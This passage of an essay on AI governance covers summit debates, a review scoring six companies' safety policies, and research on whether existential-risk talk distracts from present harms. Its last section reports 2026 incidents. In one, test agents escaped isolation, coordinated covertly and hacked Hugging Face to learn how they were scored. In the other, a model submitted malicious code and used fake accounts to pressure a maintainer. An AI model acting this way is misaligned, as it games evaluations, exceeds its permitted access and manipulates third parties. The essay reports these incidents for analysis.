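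Near the end of the article he warned that extreme risks "must not distract from existing challenges", citing social bias, hate speech and election misinformation. He made the same point to The Oxford Scientist. The warning takes up one paragraph of a long article, about as much space as Neff gave to international scanning for safety problems in her diary.

### Six companies and 42 practices

Ó hÉigeartaigh's distrust of voluntary measures drew on a review that he and others did just before the summit. On 27 October the government published 42 recommended practices for frontier AI safety, in nine categories. At its request, six companies released their safety policies the same day. The 15 reviewers, mainly researchers in AI safety, governance and forecasting, then compared the policies with the list.

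The group gave a company two points for each practice that its policy met, one if it possibly met it and none if it failed. The maximum was therefore 84 points, which they converted into a percentage. At least two people checked every score. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, reported these results:

| Company | Score | Main weakness |
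|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Little on how it collected and audited training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published policy on managing risk as models grow more capable |
| Microsoft | 75% | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished policy for managing such risks |
| OpenAI | 74% | That policy was still unpublished |
| Amazon | 58% | Little on sharing information with governments or on outside audits |
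| Meta | 48% | Weak on protecting its models from theft and monitoring misuse |

No company met the recommendations to let outsiders examine its training data or to prepare for the worst cases of misuse, for instance by being able to withdraw a model quickly. Every company met the recommendation to conduct safety research, which the reviewers took as a sign that the government had worded it too vaguely.

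The review's percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of the available points, not of the practices met. It concludes that no company met more than 82% of the practices, but a company that only "maybe" met every practice would have scored 50%. Anthropic could have earned its 82%, or 69 points, by clearly meeting as few as 27 of the 42 practices and "maybe" meeting the rest. The scoring also gave every practice equal weight, so a minor omission could lower a score as much as a dangerous one.

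The researchers assessed the companies' written policies rather than their conduct. Amazon's policy was short, so the company may have lost points for things it did but did not mention. Anthropic apparently thought the section on data meant only data from its users. The standard was also provisional. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* acknowledged that nobody had yet established best practices for frontier AI. The review is therefore good evidence of gaps in the published commitments, but much weaker evidence of which company was safest.

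One of those gaps also mattered to MCTD. In evidence to the United Nations six months earlier, it had asked technology companies to open their algorithms and data to outside auditors. An audit could show safety researchers whether training data could give a model dangerous abilities, and show novelists whether their books are in it.

At the time of the review in late October 2023, Anthropic was the only one of the six companies that had published a policy linking stricter safeguards to more capable models. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier AI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But a company can weaken a voluntary policy whenever it likes, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's case for binding rules looks stronger now than it did at Bletchley. In July 2026 Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities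 grow* (2026) reported that existential safety was the weakest category across the industry in new grades that outside reviewers had given nine companies for the Future of Life Institute.

### A disagreement about priorities

Neff and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed about what governments should address first, but they seem to have disputed few facts, if any. Both accepted that AI was already doing harm, that it needed legislation and that too few countries and communities had a voice. Neff did not dismiss frontier risks either, writing after a Fringe panel on work that they would be a burden on "us" without meaningful regulation.

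Ó hÉigeartaigh expected more data, computing power and money to keep producing more capable models. Neff might have disagreed about the pace of progress, but her diary contains no competing forecast. She quoted with approval the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt's view that frontier models were not conscious and would not become so. This does not contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning, because a model could help someone to design a chemical weapon without being conscious.

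Anyone who expects rapid progress has more reason to put frontier controls first, and so far that forecast has held up well. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, reports that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. A comment published with the statement describes AI agents that can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. The same progress also makes Neff's demands more urgent, since it leaves workers and regulators less time to adapt.

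### Later summits and the call to slow down

The AI Fringe returned to London in June 2024, after the second summit, in Seoul. On her panel, Neff called for more citizens and civil society groups to be involved in decisions about AI, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024). She had recorded the same concern about access in 2023.

A halt to building more powerful models was not up for discussion at Bletchley, though a small group of protesters outside demanded one. The Future of Life Institute had called for a moratorium in an open letter that March. Drage and McInerney discussed the letter in a podcast episode, AIhub's *The Good Robot Hot Take* (2023).

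By 2026 people at the AI companies were asking for ways to slow down. In their July statement, employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to control the pace of automated AI research. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to release increasingly powerful systems more slowly (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

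Amodei still opposed a complete stop, arguing in an essay of 30 November that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026) disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown with China.

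If any of the three centres has taken an official position on a slowdown, it has attracted little press attention. But some of their earlier work is relevant. Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts about a Chinese race to superintelligence, if they still hold, weaken one argument against a pause. Some of the controls in the 2024 report on computing power, such as the chip register, could help governments enforce a slowdown. MCTD did not mention a pause in its evidence to the United Nations, but an international body with the power to ban dangerous AI technologies could presumably order one.

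## Is the division between present harms and existential risk real?

Neff and Ó hÉigeartaigh each accepted that the other's subject mattered. Some researchers in AI ethics go further than Neff and argue that talk of extinction is already harmful because it takes attention and resources away from present harms. The argument predates ChatGPT. In 2016 Kate Crawford of Microsoft called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (Baum 2016). *Nature* made the same argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

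### The case on each side

The claim is most persuasive when it concerns scarce resources. A parliamentary committee has a limited number of sittings, and a foundation cannot spend the same money on both preventing extinction and helping people wrongly stopped by police. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) summarise a further complaint, that putting off work on present harms until speculative risks are resolved amounts to "deferred justice" because those harms fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. Some critics add that the delay suits technology companies, which cannot be sued over systems that do not exist yet.

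Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, questioned the causal steps in this reasoning. In one version, warnings about extinction create hype and investment, which then draw attention from current harms. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development then alarmed people. But they accept that technology executives who resist regulation while advocating self-regulation could be a distraction.

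The case for giving priority to extreme risks starts from ordinary risk management, which considers both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. In one survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. If such AI arrives and that estimate is right, the expected loss is about 400 million of the eight billion people now alive, not counting future generations. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a government can compensate a novelist or repeal a bad policing law.

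The 5% is a guess about something that has never happened. With high enough stakes, the same arithmetic would justify spending almost everything on a one-in-a-billion danger. So the argument holds only if the probability is more than negligible and there is some reason to think the work would reduce it.

### What five headlines did to people's worries

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

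Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential threats, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years and how large their impact would be.

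The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. "Significant" means statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Rating | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
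| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Distraction would show up as negative numbers in the last three rows. Only one number there is negative, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants consistently thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

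A commentator on the safety side concluded in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Her wording fits the evidence better. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a minister who has time for one bill must choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to the minister's choice, but their article tests the claim only on the ratings. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open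 its effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Testing the claim about funding would require knowing where the money would otherwise have gone. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. Research on biased policing lost no funding if the foundation's donors would otherwise have paid for pandemic preparedness, but it may have lost a great deal if they would have supported digital rights groups.

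Legislators' time is more clearly scarce, and the narrow agenda at Bletchley is a plausible example of distraction. But legislators can also resist distraction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts the House of Lords' warning that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers.

Warning about extinction may not be an especially good way to get the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern. Safety campaigners therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

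### Three attempts to replace the division

Researchers at CFI and CSER were arguing against the division well before Bletchley. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called it a mistake. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about today's research directions, policies and collaborations, because these could affect that future. They also argued that people working on immediate problems could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

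*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a society that AI has made more divided may cope badly with a pandemic.

These connections are real, but they don't determine how to divide a budget between present harms and existential risk. They also give the long-term camp reason to care about present harms mainly as causes of existential risk. But a jobseeker who is unfairly rejected by an algorithm has been wronged even if the decision has no effect on humanity's survival.

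Jess Whittlestone, then at CFI, and Carina Prunkl of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought that the words "near-term" and "long-term" combined several separate questions. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) distinguishes four: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree. A biased algorithm already in use, for example, could entrench inequality for generations, so it is not obviously either a near-term or a long-term problem.

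They put the first two questions on the axes of a chart. They placed the AI Now Institute in New York in the corner for current systems and immediate effects, while CFI covered much of the chart. Their own work focused on the longer-term effects of fairly near-term AI, which they thought others had neglected.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also showed how the two labels cause misunderstandings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. He and Etzioni really disagreed about whether work on the problem was already important and feasible.

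Sorting disagreements this way helps show which ones evidence could settle. Better forecasts might bring people closer on the speed of progress, but not on whether those worst off today have a stronger claim than people not yet born. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that people must still choose between harms that are certain and harms that are extreme. Their four questions also leave out power, so the chart has no axis for disputes over who sets the agenda, such as the objection that companies benefit from talk of extinction.

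In a related proposal, the University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends concentrating on problems 5 to 15 years ahead, which are close enough to foresee and far enough away to prevent. The essay is undated, but its newest references are from 2020. If it was written around then, that period has already begun.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) looks for policies that both camps could support, without trying to resolve their disagreements. Matthijs Maas was at CSER, and Charlotte Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI while working on her doctorate. The paper borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people adopt a common measure without settling why it is right. This makes sense if the problem is urgent and the argument about reasons is unlikely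 to end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about in this way.

Stix and Maas suggested four areas for such agreements: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from opaque attempts to steer people's behaviour. For example, two people can support the same law on disinformation even if one is worried about the next election and the other about whether a society that cannot agree on facts could handle a catastrophe. Stix and Maas also thought policymakers listen more to a united group of experts. In the 1960s such a group helped prepare the ground for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, whereas nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result.

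They acknowledged that an agreement may end a useful argument too early or collapse when circumstances change. It may also be just a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", that neither resolves the differences nor produces a policy. Disclosure of training data, which both camps could use, is a better candidate for agreement.

Open models, which anyone can download, are much harder to agree about. Restricting them may prevent misuse, but it also leaves more power with the companies that control access. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the central disagreement here as how much centralised control is justified. Setting aside people's reasons does little to help them agree when those reasons lead to opposite policies.

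### A dispute within existential risk research

Concern for democracy also divides researchers who study existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. They thought the study of global catastrophes was vital, but objected to its most influential approach, which they called the techno-utopian approach.

Cremer and Kemp found three beliefs behind this approach. Transhumanism is the view that developing beyond present human biology is valuable. Total utilitarianism holds that we should aim for the greatest total well-being, so adding more happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations, the best choice is the one with the best expected effects on the far future. Together, these beliefs can imply that losing trillions of possible future lives is worse than almost anything that happens to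 people now.

The beliefs also affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both extinction and a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe under this definition. CSER's definition would not cover this case, because civilisation would not have collapsed.

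Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular belief may be true, but they object to letting a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group decide which risks humanity should take. They point out that the field depends heavily on rich donors, including CSER's co-founder Tallinn. They also criticise the philosopher Toby Ord for calling AI the largest existential risk of the next century and then recommending research into safe superhuman AI instead of delay or democratic control. To correct this, they want to bring a wider range of people into the field, hold public deliberation on its policies, and separate estimating the chance of extinction from deciding which future is best.

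The paper's reception became part of the dispute. *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* says that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication for fear of offending funders. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it pays for much existential risk research. Several funders replied that they would not penalise such criticism, and some offered to pay for more of it. Their replies were reassuring about their intentions, but researchers may censor themselves even if no funder would punish them.

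Other replies dealt with the argument. One reader complained that the paper covered too much, asserted many points without defending them and hardly considered why someone might prefer to speed up protective technologies rather than ban dangerous ones. The reader also asked how a democracy could include future generations. This is a serious problem for Cremer and Kemp, because the people with most to lose from extinction cannot vote. It is less serious in the case of AI if the danger is only a few years away, since most of the potential victims are already alive.

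It is also unclear how dominant the techno-utopian approach still is. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, distinguishes several waves of research with different definitions and values. It appears in the same 2024 anthology as a new edition of *Democratising Risk*, so the criticism is at least part of the field's own literature.

### How far apart the two communities are

Two recent studies measured how separate AI ethics and AI safety research are. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on ethics or safety. They found that 83.1% of co-author collaborations stayed within one field, well above the roughly 50% expected if members of two similarly sized groups chose co-authors at random.

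The headline figure of 83.1% doesn't show how many people work across both fields. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both. The rates for each side, 73.5% in safety and 68.2% in ethics, produce exactly 83.1% if the calculation has only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out these mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. But a single stray keyword was enough to count an author as mixed, so not all of them do much to connect the fields.

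Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% after the field labels were shuffled at random. Most of this concentration arises because a few researchers write with a great many others, as happens in most sciences. Roytburg and Miller's measure of reach is better evidence of a gap. Five steps along a chain of co-authors connected 16.9% of pairs from opposite fields, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

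Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers to study what researchers in each field wrote about the other. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and checked 272 of the results themselves. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the rest, 72 mentioned both sets of concerns without really combining them, 59 tried to connect the two fields, and only 32 attacked the other side's approach outright. Three quarters of the ethics papers never referred to safety research, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics.

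Open hostility is therefore rare in research papers, although it may be more common on social media. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores don't measure intent. Someone writing about fair lending has no obvious reason to mention extinction. They also found that the two fields share many concerns, including unreliable benchmarks, opaque models and weak governance, but usually study them separately.

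Neither study tested the distraction claim. Two communities can ignore each other and still compete for the same grants, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explicitly excluded funding from their study. But the conferences that Roytburg and Miller examined published slightly more papers purely on ethics (2,959) than purely on safety (2,874), so safety has not crowded out ethics there.

### When AI agents break into other people's systems

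In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the following month. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

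The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident that month, which it described in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. It reported that no harm resulted.

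Loss of control, at least on this scale, is now a present harm. Hugging Face was a victim and had no part in OpenAI's test. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a remark Prunkl and Whittlestone quote as an example of scepticism. The comparison no longer works for rogue agents. Their behaviour is now also a question of accountability. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November that California was suing OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A state suing a company over damage to others is much closer to MCTD's usual subject than to speculation about superintelligence.

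The incidents are weaker evidence about extinction, because breaking into a website to learn about a test is far from threatening humanity. People will disagree about whether more capable agents would go further. Those who blame poor isolation will want better security, while those who think training itself teaches models to pursue scores by any means will expect worse from the next generation and have more reason to want a slowdown.

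Agreement on that point would still leave open the moral question of how much future people count and the political question of whether companies, governments or the public should decide which risks to take. It would not end the competition for resources either.
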